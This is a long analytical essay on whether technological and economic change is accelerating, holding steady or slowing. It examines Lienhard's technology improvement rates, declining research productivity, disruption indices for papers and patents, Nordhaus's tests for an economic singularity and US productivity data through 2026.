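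The Federal Reserve speech suggests that AI may spread much faster than earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies that many industries can use. But a firm counts as a user even if AI has changed very little of its work. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies affect the whole economy only after spreading through many sectors over a long period. Electricity is the standard example. Gordon cites the historian Paul David, who counted almost four decades between the opening of Edison's power station in Manhattan in 1882 and the productivity surge of the early 1920s.

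If AI took as long, counting from 2022, its main effects would come in the 2060s, and a comparison that ended in thirty years would miss most of them. DeLong (2026), in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*, expects AI to matter far more than Bitcoin but sees no evidence yet that it is rapidly overturning society. The lack of such evidence so far is consistent with either a slow start or a small effect.

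### Whose life, and which parts of it

Murphy, Nordmann and Gordon draw heavily on changes that anyone can see in a house or a street. Information technology changes less visible things, such as how offices handle records and how people look up unfamiliar facts. Gordon replies that food, clothing, shelter, transport and health make up most of what people care about, and that information technology has improved these only slowly. His spending figure is weak support for this, because people may spend a small share of their income on a product whose price has collapsed as it rapidly improved. Hours of use would be a fairer measure of information technology's place in people's lives.

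Evidence from medicine seems to support Gordon, who argues that progress was faster between 1940 and 1970, when antibiotics, chemotherapy and treatments for heart disease arrived. Murphy adds that research funding has risen enormously, so each dollar now buys less progress, although he says he is not an expert. But Kavanagh and colleagues attribute most of the early fall in mortality to clean water, safer food, waste disposal, better housing and public education, with medicine playing a later and smaller part. Mortality therefore reflects how widely cities and governments applied existing knowledge as well as how fast new knowledge appeared. It should still be part of the comparison because gains such as lower infant mortality fall outside GDP, as a review published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes.

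People's impressions are a poor guide because every generation tends to find its own period exceptional. ITIF quotes the historian Henry Adams, who felt that the electric dynamo he saw in Paris in 1900 had broken his "historical neck", and the futurist Alvin Toffler, who in 1970 compared the changes of his time to the beginning of civilisation. Statistics can also give very different results depending on which one is chosen. In the interview, DeLong says that an unskilled London worker's daily wage bought 5,000 calories in 1870 and 2.4 million in 2010. That is a 480-fold rise, while average world income rose about ninefold over the same period.

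The result of a comparison depends on the country as much as on the indicator. Gordon applies his special century only to the United States, and notes that Western Europe and Japan largely caught up after 1950 and that China is catching up now. One of Murphy's readers objected that most of the world still lacked things Americans had taken for granted for decades. Daily life could therefore be changing faster than ever for most people while it changes more slowly in America. A worldwide comparison includes this catching up, which spreads old inventions and will eventually end. Countries at the technological frontier are therefore a better place to look for signs of a singularity.

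### A comparison that others can repeat

Sociologists have already made something close to a repeatable comparison between generations. Robert and Helen Lynd studied the white residents of Muncie, Indiana, in 1924 and looked at how their lives had changed since 1885. Researchers returned in the 1930s, the 1970s and the 1990s. In 1924, 94% of high-school students agreed that Christianity was the one true religion and that everyone should convert to it. The share was 41% in 1977 and 42% in 1999. Each team could ask the same question again, so the researchers didn't have to rely on people's memories of what they used to believe. Kavanagh and colleagues think a fifth study would be valuable.

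For technology, the periods could be 1965–1995, 1995–2025 and 2025–2055, with an interim check in 2040. Researchers would fix the indicators now and date every technology by when people used it. To avoid choosing memorable gadgets, they could draw a random sample of activities from time-use diaries and spending surveys at the end of each period. As in Murphy's sleeper test, they would ask whether someone could have done each activity thirty years earlier, and how much time and money it would have taken.

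The table shows what to expect in 2025–2055 on each path. The first two rows use DeLong's model, in which productivity rises fivefold in the transformed part of the economy and by 25% elsewhere. The 10% and 40% are examples of a clear change from his estimate of 20%. The other rows compare 2025–2055 with 1995–2025.

| Indicator | Slowing | Constant-pace | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy transformed | 10% | 20% | 40% |
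| Rise in average productivity | 1.6-fold | 2-fold | 2.75-fold |
| Sampled activities that were impossible or far costlier thirty years earlier | Fewer | About as many | More |
| Change in the mix of occupations | Smaller | About the same | Larger |
| Yearly percentage fall in death rates before old age | Smaller | About the same | Larger |
| Time for new products to go from 10% to 50% of homes | Longer | About the same | Shorter |

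Counting from when 10% of homes have a product avoids disputes over its invention date. Faster adoption alone should not count as acceleration, because products can spread faster while each one has less effect. The share of the economy transformed is the most informative row, but DeLong's estimate of a fifth is too rough to serve as a baseline. Researchers would first have to measure that share in the same way for 1965–1995 and 1995–2025.

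We could already learn something about AI from the check in 2040. If American firms keep adopting it at six percentage points a year, half of them will be using it by about 2031. That would leave nine years to see whether the mix of occupations starts to change faster than it did between 1995 and 2025.

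## Improvement rates of individual technologies and the research behind them

Comparing generations is easier for a single technology than for life as a whole, because people have measured some qualities of devices such as clocks and steam engines for centuries. In *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, the engineer John Lienhard (1979) asked by what factor, n, a technology improves in thirty years, which he took to be an inventor's full productive life. He supposed that inventors and their customers come to expect a certain percentage improvement per generation from each kind of device, and neither demand nor absorb more. On this assumption, quality grows exponentially as Q = Q₀n^(t/30), where Q₀ is the initial quality and t is the time in years.

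### Fourteen technologies

Lienhard included a technology only if people were eager to improve it and were limited only by their ingenuity. He left out size for its own sake, such as the height of buildings and the span of bridges. He ended a technology's record when a different kind of device replaced it or when it was "complete", meaning that inventions could no longer improve it indefinitely. The steam engine's record ends in 1850, for example, because materials and the laws of thermodynamics limited its efficiency after that.

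The table gives his results. The time constant, T = 30/ln n, is the number of years in which quality grows by a factor of e, about 2.72. The growth rate is 1/T, so a shorter time constant means faster improvement.

| Technology | Quality | n | T in years | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clock | Accuracy | 1.95 | 45.1 | 1400–1920 |
| Steam engine | Efficiency | 2.5 | 32.6 | 1742–1850 |
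| Flight | Maximum height | 2.64 | 31.0 | 1792–1961 |
| Land transport | Speed | 1.86 | 48.5 | 1803–1965 |
| Well drilling | Depth | 2.52 | 32.5 | 1841–1962 |
| Refrigeration | Coldness | 21.5 | 9.8 | 1860–1936 |
| Diving vehicles | Depth | 3.46 | 24.2 | 1865–1960 |
| Electric light bulb | Light per watt | 6.4 | 16.1 | 1880–1960 |
| Air transport | Speed | 10.1 | 13 | 1884–1967 |
| Radio | Broadcast frequency | 18,500 | 3.1 | 1896–1960 |
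| Liquid-fuelled rocket | Maximum height | 807 | 4.5 | 1926–1957 |
| Particle accelerators | Particle energy | 100,000 | 2.6 | 1930–1960 |
| Computers | Bits per addition time | 1 trillion | 1.1 | 1945–1970 |
| Integrated circuits | Components per circuit | 2 billion | 1.4 | 1959–1976 |

Lienhard concluded that an established technology keeps improving at the same rate. Land vehicles became 1.86 times as fast in each generation from the early nineteenth century onwards, even after aircraft overtook them following the First World War.

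But newer technologies improved faster than older ones. The four that began before 1832 had time constants between 31 and 49 years, so quality roughly doubled in a working life. For the ten that began later, Lienhard fitted the time constant as T = 40e^(−(t − 1832)/35.8), where t is the year the technology began, so T halves for every 25 years later that a technology starts. He thought technology had started to "breed more technology" in the 1830s, and linked the change to professional engineers and, later, industrial research laboratories.

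If he was right, we could never detect acceleration by following one technology, because its growth rate is fixed from the start. Acceleration would come only from new technologies, with those begun in one generation improving 2.3 times as fast as those begun in the generation before. The growth rate of the newest technologies would itself grow by about 2.8% a year, which is the accelerating path without a singularity.

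### Extending the line to 2019

By Lienhard's formula, a device invented in 1979 should improve by a factor of e every eight months, and a technology begun in 2019 should do so about every 79 days. The newer technology would improve about a hundredfold in a year and by a factor of 10^60 in thirty years, which is more than any physical quantity can improve. Even a technology that could improve a millionfold would reach its limit in three years, so the formula must eventually fail or describe only very short bursts of improvement.

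It had already failed for some well-known technologies that began before 2019. The table compares the line with the fall in their prices. The figure for light-emitting diodes, or LEDs, comes from Haitz's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of their light falls tenfold per decade. The genome figure comes from the cost records of the US National Human Genome Research Institute. The battery figure comes from *Re-examining Rates of Lithium-Ion Battery Technology Improvement and Cost Decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2021), which found that prices fell by about 97% between 1991 and 2018.

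| Technology | Start | T on Lienhard's line | T from prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon solar cells | 1954 | 16 months | About 10 years |
| Visible LEDs | 1962 | 13 months | About 4 years |
| DNA sequencing | 1977 | 8 months | 1.7 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991 | 6 months | About 8 years |

Lienhard measured performance, not price, and by that measure batteries fall even further short of his line. The energy that a kilogram of lithium-ion cells can store has roughly tripled in thirty years, which is close to the steam engine's pace in the eighteenth century. AI has also improved more slowly than the line predicts. METR's record of AI time horizons, which begins in 2019, shows a doubling every seven months. That is a time constant of about ten months, not the predicted 79 days. Four technologies and one AI measure can't establish an average for everything invented since the 1950s,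 but they show that a later start does not guarantee faster improvement.

The rule that established technologies keep improving at the same rate has also predicted poorly. Lienhard's figure for integrated circuits means that the number of components doubled about every year, which would have produced a two-billionfold increase between 1976 and 2006. But in 1975 Gordon Moore, who had first described the trend in 1965, revised his forecast from a doubling every year to one every two years. This slower rate held up fairly well, and it gives an increase of only about 33,000-fold over the same thirty years.

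Land speed slowed too. Lienhard's table lists a car reaching 614 miles per hour in 1965. At Lienhard's rate of increase, the record would have been nearly 1,200 by 1997, but it was 763, and nobody has beaten it since. The speed record for crewed powered aircraft dates from 1967.

Lienhard could reply that these technologies were complete, or that people no longer cared about improving them. He did predict that interest in faster aircraft would fade. But if a technology counts as complete whenever its growth slows, no slowdown could disprove the rule. To test it, someone would have to specify the physical limit and the measure of motivation before the slowdown.

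### How the choice of examples shapes the trend

Several of Lienhard's time constants depend heavily on how he measured quality. For refrigeration, he used the inverse of the absolute temperature, which grows without limit as the temperature approaches absolute zero, and found a 21.5-fold improvement per generation. If he had counted degrees below room temperature, the same experiments would have given about 1.8-fold, less than his figure for clocks. His choice is reasonable for physicists, who find each further step towards absolute zero harder than the last, but someone who wanted to keep food cold would prefer to count degrees below room temperature.

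Estimates of how fast computers improved also differ. Lienhard's figure, taken from a 1973 paper by Chauncey Starr and Richard Rudman, implies that performance doubled about every nine months between 1945 and 1970. Kurzweil found that speed per dollar doubled every two years between 1950 and 1966.

The start date matters as much as the scale. Lienhard explains that the need for oxygen limited how high people could go until 1923, and he calculates the improvement in maximum height from that year. But his table dates the technology from 1792, and a time constant of 31 years looks normal for that date. If he had dated it from 1923, his line would have predicted a time constant of about three years, and height records would have been a large exception.

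Young technologies may also improve fast because they are young. In 1783, balloonists in Paris rose to 84 feet on 15 October and to 9,000 feet on 1 December, an improvement by a factor of e every ten days. That rate, measured over those weeks alone, is faster than even the line's prediction for 2019. Lienhard's records cover 520 years for clocks but only 17 for integrated circuits, so the newer technologies had less time to slow down.

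The kinds of technology on the list also change over time. Radio, computers and integrated circuits handle signals, while clocks, steam engines and vehicles have to move matter. If we leave out radio, computers, integrated circuits and particle accelerators, the time constants of the six remaining technologies begun after 1832 still shrink, but by a factor of e every 48 years instead of every 36. This result also depends a good deal on the rocket. So the trend in Lienhard's sample is probably not just a shift to electronics, but six technologies are far too few to establish a law of history. Technologies that had improved slowly since 1900 were also less likely to appear in record books or attract forecasters' attention.

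### What the larger datasets add

Later researchers collected many more records. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies to compare several forecasting rules. These included a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts, but the two were hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially.

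They would differ if production growth slowed. Suppose cost falls 20% with each doubling of total production. If total production grows 30% a year, cost falls by about 8% a year. At 15% growth, it falls by only about 4%. Under Wright's law, slower production growth would therefore be a leading indicator of slower improvement.

In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) modelled the costs of 53 technologies as random walks. The model assumes that the logarithm of cost falls at a constant average rate and that each year's random shock permanently shifts the level. It gives realistic margins of error for forecasts. It also suggests that averaging many technologies would be a better test for a change of pace than following one famous technology. For a single technology whose yearly improvement has a scatter of 10 percentage points, comparing two thirty-year periods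 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points in average yearly improvement. Averaging fifty such technologies with independent shocks would lower the detectable difference to about 1 point. Shared shocks, such as recessions and changes in energy prices, would make the gain smaller.

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative Empirical Trends in Technical Performance*, studied performance instead of cost. An exponential fitted well in all 28 fields they examined, with improvement rates from about 3% a year for electric motors to about 65% for optical communications. Even the fastest rate was below Lienhard's figures for computers and integrated circuits half a century earlier, which is hard to reconcile with time constants that keep shrinking.

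The best evidence for acceleration comes from information technology. In *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues analysed six long records of how well people could store, transmit and process information, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. In all six, they could reject steady exponential growth, and doubling times had shortened.

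These records join successive technologies that do the same job, so they don't contradict the steady rates found within single technologies. When a faster-improving device replaces a slower-improving one, the growth rate in the combined record rises even if neither device has started improving faster. The rate can also fall if the next device improves more slowly or never arrives.

Processors are a recent example of slowing. According to the textbook *Computer Architecture*, by John Hennessy and David Patterson, single-core performance rose by about 52% a year between 1986 and 2003, but by only about 3.5% a year between 2015 and 2018. Designers turned to multi-core and specialised chips, which kept total computing power rising for work that could be split up. A record of single-core speed would therefore show slowing even if the fastest hardware for a suitable task were still improving steadily.

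For most technologies, the larger datasets support the constant-pace path, though the rates differ widely between technologies. They don't reproduce Lienhard's line. None of these studies tests whether a representative sample of new technologies improves faster than those of a generation ago, which would be the proper follow-up to his work.

### The research behind a steady rate

Two technologies can improve at the same steady rate while one needs more researchers every year and the other doesn't. Economists measure this difference using research productivity, which is the rate of improvement divided by the research effort behind it. If research productivity halves, maintaining the same rate of improvement takes twice the effort.

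Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated both terms for several technologies and for the whole economy. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives an effective number of researchers. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since density grew by about 35% a year throughout, research productivity fell to less than an eighteenth of its original level.

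| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% |
| Corn and soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4% to −10% |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% |

The range for crops reflects different crops and narrower or broader definitions of the relevant research. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues also measured progress in years of life saved. Each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Across the American economy, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while research productivity fell 41-fold, so growth in total factor productivity, the usual proxy for technology, declined.

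What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of the economics of innovation, also finds that improvement in a range of fields takes more and more research. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, notes that Böing and Hünermund extended the method from the United States to China and Germany in 2020 and found falling research productivity there too.

Growth can therefore look steady even when a slowdown is coming. In the Jones model described earlier, if twice as many researchers produce ideas twice as fast, the growth rate is g = δLA^(−β), where L is the number of researchers. The growth rate falls as A rises unless L keeps growing. Suppose chip companies had stopped adding researchers when density was growing 35% a year and research productivity was falling 6.8% a year. The growth rate after t years would be 35%/(1 + 0.068t). It would halve in about 15 years and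 fall to 11.5% after 30. The decline is gradual because slower progress uses up the easier ideas more slowly.

If research effort stayed constant, the figures for the whole economy imply that 2% growth would fall to about 0.8% after a generation. To keep growth at 2%, the United States would have to double its research effort about every 13 years, or raise it fivefold in 30 years. It managed similar increases in the past by educating more people and spending more on research. Other countries can also add researchers, and AI systems might eventually do the work of some researchers. But the share of people who do research can't keep rising fivefold every generation.

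Growth doesn't have to slow just because ideas get harder to find. *Scientific stagnation*, a collection of notes on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, points out that the effort devoted to a problem can rise exponentially along with its difficulty. It adds that new technologies may start with easy problems of their own, which would reset research productivity to a high level.

### Harder to find, or harder to sell?

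The size of the decline depends on how researchers' output is measured. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a post on an economics research centre's website, questions why the benchmark should be a constant percentage gain per researcher. Chip density rose about three-million-fold over the period, and so did the number of components added each year. Measured by components added per researcher, productivity therefore rose well over 100,000-fold.

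Across the whole economy, each research worker's contribution to productivity growth fell whether growth is measured in absolute or percentage terms, but the fall is larger in percentage terms. The economist Benjamin Jones, whom *Scientific stagnation* quotes at length, compared American research workers in 1900 and 2000. Their number had grown 19-fold and the economy's productivity about 6-fold. With steady percentage growth, the absolute gain each year had also grown about 6-fold, so each worker contributed 6/19, or about a third, as much as a worker in 1900. In percentage terms, each contributed only a nineteenth as much. The percentage figure is the relevant one here because the three paths are defined by growth rates.

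Jones blames a growing burden of knowledge. The people behind the 20th century's great inventions and discoveries typically began active research at 23 in 1900 but at 31 in 2000, and their most productive age rose from about 30 to nearly 40. They did not make up for the later start by doing more work in old age. Physics was an exception during the rise of quantum mechanics. Prize-winning physicists became younger, and the share who did their winning work by age 30 peaked at 31% in 1923. They mostly cited recent papers, which suggests that a revolution can make old knowledge unnecessary and shorten the training that research requires. A sustained fall in the age of major inventors would therefore be a plausible early sign of acceleration.

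An article in the magazine Asterisk proposes a different explanation, that ideas may have become harder to sell. If new products reach the market slowly, or better firms fail to take business from worse ones, research will add less to the economy even if researchers invent as well as ever. In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in 45 years of American data. Patents per researcher had risen, and the link between a firm's patents and its growth was fairly stable, but the part of growth unrelated to patents had declined.

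Patents are a weak measure of ideas because companies can split one invention across several patents. The explanation also fits the economy better than it fits chips or crops. Engineers can count the transistors on a chip whether or not it sells, and sustaining the growth in that count took 18 times the effort. The objection is serious for the economy-wide figures, though, because a fall in research productivity could come from markets, regulation or slow adoption, none of which is strong evidence of how many good ideas remain.

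### Innovations per head

In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner took about 7,200 innovations from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873 and, by the time he wrote, had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. *Scientific stagnation* reports a similar result from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*, with scientific productivity per person peaking in the late 1800s. Murray tried to reduce the bias towards recent events by using only references written after 1950 about work done before then.

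The total number of innovations per year was still higher in 2005 than in 1600. Seven per billion people amounts to about four a year in 1600, when the population was roughly 550 million, and about 45 a year in 2005. Huebner's result is therefore compatible with more innovation than ever before. The decline he found resembles falling research productivity, except that he divides by the whole population rather than by the number of researchers. Most of the population growth since 1873 happened in countries where few people had the education or money to do research, so the rate per person could fall even if inventors were just as productive as before.

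Huebner's list may have the opposite bias to the milestone lists of Modis and Kurzweil, because a historian who waits until an invention's importance is clear will leave out many recent ones.

Huebner's second measure was US patents per US resident, which had peaked in 1915. The rate has since passed that peak. US residents received about 167,000 patents for inventions in 2019, or 51 per 100,000 people. The 1915 figure was at most 43, even counting patents granted to foreigners. Companies now patent more for legal and strategic reasons, so the higher rate doesn't prove a revival, but patents per resident no longer support his claim of decline.

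### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Counts of papers and patents give a trivial improvement the same weight as a breakthrough. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) tried to separate the two using citations in 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010.

Their measure, the CD index, is based on the idea that a disruptive work makes its predecessors less relevant. Each later work that cites a paper or any of its references receives a score: +1 if it cites only the paper, −1 if it cites both the paper and one of its references, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average of these scores, usually calculated five years after publication. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because later biologists no longer needed the models it replaced.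 A 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham on calculating electronic structure, which also contributed to a Nobel prize, scores −0.22 because it built on theorems that people went on citing.

Between 1945 and 2010, the average index fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. For patents on computers and communications, it fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010. Titles also came to use a smaller variety of words, with verbs such as "produce" and "determine" becoming less common and verbs such as "improve" and "enhance" more common.

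But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed almost constant. The average fell because the amount of less disruptive work grew. AFP (2023) quotes Park as saying that people are "not getting any less innovative as a species". The historian Jérôme Lamy told AFP that pressure to publish had forced academics to split their work into more papers, which would lower the average without reducing the number of discoveries.

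The constant number of highly disruptive works is the more important result for judging whether technological change is accelerating, steady or slowing. If each such work improves technology by about the same percentage, a constant number per year means a constant growth rate. If each adds the same absolute amount, growth is linear and the growth rate falls. We can't determine from citations which is true. In either case, many more researchers now produce about the same number of these works, which matches the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found.

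Critics question whether the average fell at all, and their simplest objection is about missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later work can cite both the paper and its references, so the paper scores the maximum of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that such papers are more common in older records and account for the decline. Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline remains statistically significant when these papers are excluded, and that their critics had used a database with nearly three times as many of them. A statistically significant decline can still be much smaller than the one first reported, so the reply supports the direction of the trend more strongly than its size.

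The patent result has a more specific weakness, which is that its database begins in 1976. A patent granted in 1980 mostly cites patents from before 1976, which are missing from the data, so early patents look more disruptive than they were. *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2024) attributes 88% of the decline between 1980 and 2010 to this gap. This explanation fits the original graph, in which the index falls fastest in the early years and levels off between about 2000 and 2005, when fewer of the cited patents were missing.

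Longer reference lists also lower the index, as Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argued in *The Disruption Index Is Biased by Citation Inflation* (2024). Suppose a work citing a paper has a 3% chance of also citing each of the paper's references. With ten references, 26% of the works that cite the paper will also cite at least one of them. With forty, 70% will, although the paper is no less original. Park and colleagues adjusted for changes in citation practice and still found a decline, but the result depends on how well the adjustment works.

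The patent evidence is now too weak to show that technological change is slowing. The evidence from papers is somewhat better because the changes in wording don't depend on citations, although a growing literature will also repeat more words. Neither series will be a good leading indicator until researchers agree on a version of the index whose results don't change when reference lists grow or databases improve.

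### Readings that would mark each path

A useful programme would take a random sample of technologies from patent classes or product catalogues, use a fixed measure of quality for each, and keep tracking those that stall. The table shows the readings to expect over the next thirty years, compared with the last thirty.

| Indicator | Slowing | Constant-pace | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average improvement rate for the same set of jobs, including replacements | Falls | About the same | Rises |
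| Improvement rate of newly begun technologies, compared at the same age | Lower | About the same | Higher |
| Research effort and research productivity | Effort grows too slowly to offset falling productivity | Effort grows just fast enough to offset it | Effort more than offsets it, or productivity rises |
| Highly disruptive works per year, with complete citation data | Fewer | About as many | More |

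The first row covers tasks such as storing energy or sending data, because a record of one device would miss any acceleration that comes from replacing it. Comparing new technologies with older ones at the same age removes the advantage that Lienhard's later examples had from being younger. The last row relies on the assumption that each disruptive work improves technology by a similar percentage.

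Research effort should give the earliest warning of slowing. If it stopped growing while ideas kept getting harder to find, spending and employment statistics would show the change within a few years. In the chip example, after five years density would still be growing by about 26% a year, down from 35%, and someone looking only at density might attribute the drop to a few bad years.

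## Productivity, capital and interest rates as warning signs

For decades computers have become cheaper at a pace few other products have matched, but the economy has not grown faster as a result. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015) modelled the conditions under which progress in one sector would speed up the rest of the economy, and tested the model's predictions on American data. In a revision, he counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity (Nordhaus, 2017). In the introduction to the journal version (Nordhaus, 2021; reprinted on an investment blog as *Professor Nordhaus*, 2024), he tentatively concluded that a singularity is not near, but that his tests could give early warning of one. He hoped they would become a running record of whether the economy was stagnating, accelerating or growing steadily.

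### When cheap information speeds up everything else

The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Nordhaus argues that this need not affect total growth, because nearly everything people buy also takes labour, energy and materials to produce. The effect depends on how easily information can replace these other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If information becomes 1% cheaper relative to everything else, buyers use σ% more of it relative to everything else. Spending is price times quantity, so as information gets cheaper, its share of spending rises only if σ is above 1.

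Suppose consumers spend 10% of their money on information, and productivity grows 10% a year in that sector and not at all elsewhere. Total consumption at first grows 1% a year. If the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, information's share of spending rises to 19% after thirty years, and total growth rises to 1.9%. If the elasticity is 0.75, the share falls to 5% and growth to 0.5%. Even with the higher elasticity, growth can never exceed 10%, the rate of the fastest sector, so consumers' choices alone can cause acceleration but not a singularity.

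In the next table, firms combine a fixed amount of labour with information capital, meaning computers, software and similar assets. Output starts at 1, and each input initially earns half of all income.

| Elasticity | Output after capital rises 1,000-fold | Output after it rises a million-fold | Capital's final share of income | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 14 | 3% | Slowing |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | 50% | Constant-pace |
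| 1.25 | 96 | 42,000 | 94% | Accelerating |

With an elasticity of 0.8, output can never exceed 16, however cheap computing becomes, because firms run short of labour. With an elasticity of 1.25, the second thousandfold rise in capital raises output far more than the first.

Growth can then become explosive because firms reinvest part of their output in more information capital. Once production relies almost entirely on capital, output grows at the rate h + sY/K, where h is the rate at which the technology improves, s is the share of output that people save, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Better technology raises Y/K at the rate h, so the growth rate rises exponentially. Output then follows what Ord calls a double exponential, which grows faster than an exponential but is finite at every date.

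Nordhaus simulated an economy with fixed labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improves 10% a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages were rising 200% a year by year 80, although workers received a share of income that approached zero. Growth passed 20% at about the time capital's share of income passed 80%, and he used that 80% share as the threshold for extrapolating dates for a singularity.

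The feedback in this model comes from investment, not research. If AI made research much faster, some of Nordhaus's indicators would change only afterwards, so the indicators test for only one route to a singularity.

### What consumers buy

Nordhaus tested the demand side with American data on up to 90 categories of consumer spending. Over 1929–2012, a category whose relative price rose 1% typically gained about 0.4% in spending share, whereas it would have lost share if demand were elastic. The pattern he found is the "cost disease" that the economist William Baumol described, in which slowly improving services such as live music take up a growing share of people's budgets.

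The effect slows growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, and it has weakened. The estimate for 1990–2013 is slightly on the side of elastic demand, though it could easily be zero. Nordhaus's conclusion that demand is not causing growth to accelerate is right for the whole record but less certain for the computer age.

He examined six information-technology categories separately. As a group, they took a rising share of spending while their prices fell. But photographic equipment lost share as it became cheaper, while the share spent on internet access rose about 25% a year between 1990 and 2012. Most people had no internet access in 1990, so its share would have risen sharply whatever the elasticity.

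### How firms produce

Nordhaus's other tests are on the supply side, where a singularity is possible.

| Quantity | Prediction before a singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Extrapolated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1 | Too close to 1 to tell | None |
| Productivity growth | Rises | Fell after the 1950s | None |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rising by almost half a point a year | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
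| Capital per unit of output | Rises faster and faster | Fell slowly | None |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Rising slowly | Over a century away |
| Productivity growth outside information technology | Rises, if statistics miss improvements in computers | No general rise | None |

The elasticity is the most important number in the model and the hardest to measure. Published estimates for capital and labour range from about 0.7 to 1.25. For 1948–2014, Nordhaus estimates 1.08 if he assumes technology favours neither input and 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias towards one, so whether the elasticity exceeds 1 depends on this assumption. For information-processing equipment, he found 1.57 over 1929–2015 but 0.71 since 2000.

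These estimates also describe machines that could do only part of most jobs. Nordhaus compares going from two pilots to one, which doubles output per pilot, with going from one pilot to none, which removes the limit that pilots place on output. An elasticity measured while every aircraft still needs a pilot is weak evidence of what happens once aircraft need none. He also describes work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which people keep inventing new tasks as machines take over the old ones. Labour can then keep its share of income through a long period of automation, unless machines come to automate tasks faster than people invent them.

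Nordhaus measured productivity using total factor productivity, which is the growth in output left over after subtracting the growth in labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income. Averaged by decade, its growth since 1890 rose to a peak in the 1950s and then fell, and it averaged 1.0% a year between 2000 and 2014. He considered this decisive evidence against current acceleration, but he considered any future acceleration weak evidence of a particular cause, because productivity can speed up for many reasons.

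Capital's share passed the test, but the reasons are uncertain. Nordhaus counted all income other than pay as capital income, including housing rents, and some economists attribute much of the rise in capital's share to housing or to measurement. His date of 2100 assumes that the share rises in a straight line. In his model capital accumulates faster and faster, so if the model is right, the date is probably too late.

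The capital–output ratio is a poor test of whether a singularity is approaching. Nordhaus expected capital, adjusted for quality, to outgrow output. Private fixed assets fell relative to output throughout 1960–2012, although information-processing equipment rose by 4% to 6% a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a website that updates several of Nordhaus's tests each month, omits the ratio because its direction is ambiguous. Capital might accumulate before it automates much, which would raise the ratio, but eventually each unit should produce more and more, which would lower it. A falling ratio is therefore not evidence against a singularity.

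Information capital, which consists of information-processing equipment and intellectual property (including software and research), rose from 4.6% of private assets in 1960 to 9.1% in 1990 and 10.1% in 2012. At its average growth rate over the whole period, it would reach 80% around 2150. Computers fell from 0.7% to 0.5% of assets after 1990 because their prices fell faster than the quantity firms bought rose.

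The first draft also tested wages and the price of capital, and both tests were negative, according to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Wage growth should speed up before a singularity, but across the whole economy it fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% between 2000 and 2013.

### The figures for 2026

Nordhaus's data end well before the current wave of AI. The table gives more recent growth rates, in per cent, for American private business outside farming. The first row comes from *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, and the second from the companion series.

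| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.0 | −1.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Total factor productivity | 3.9 | −1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

US output per hour has kept growing at a good pace. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports an annualised rise of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. The rise over the whole year, which is less erratic, was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026*, commenting on earlier figures, notes that people have been discussing a possible revival for several quarters.

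Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. If the standard deviation of yearly growth is 1.5 points (it was about 1.8 in 2021–2025), chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.7 points between periods of these lengths, which is as large as the observed difference. Growth in the earlier period was also unusually weak because the period began with the financial crisis. The recent rate of 2.2% is close to the average since 1947.

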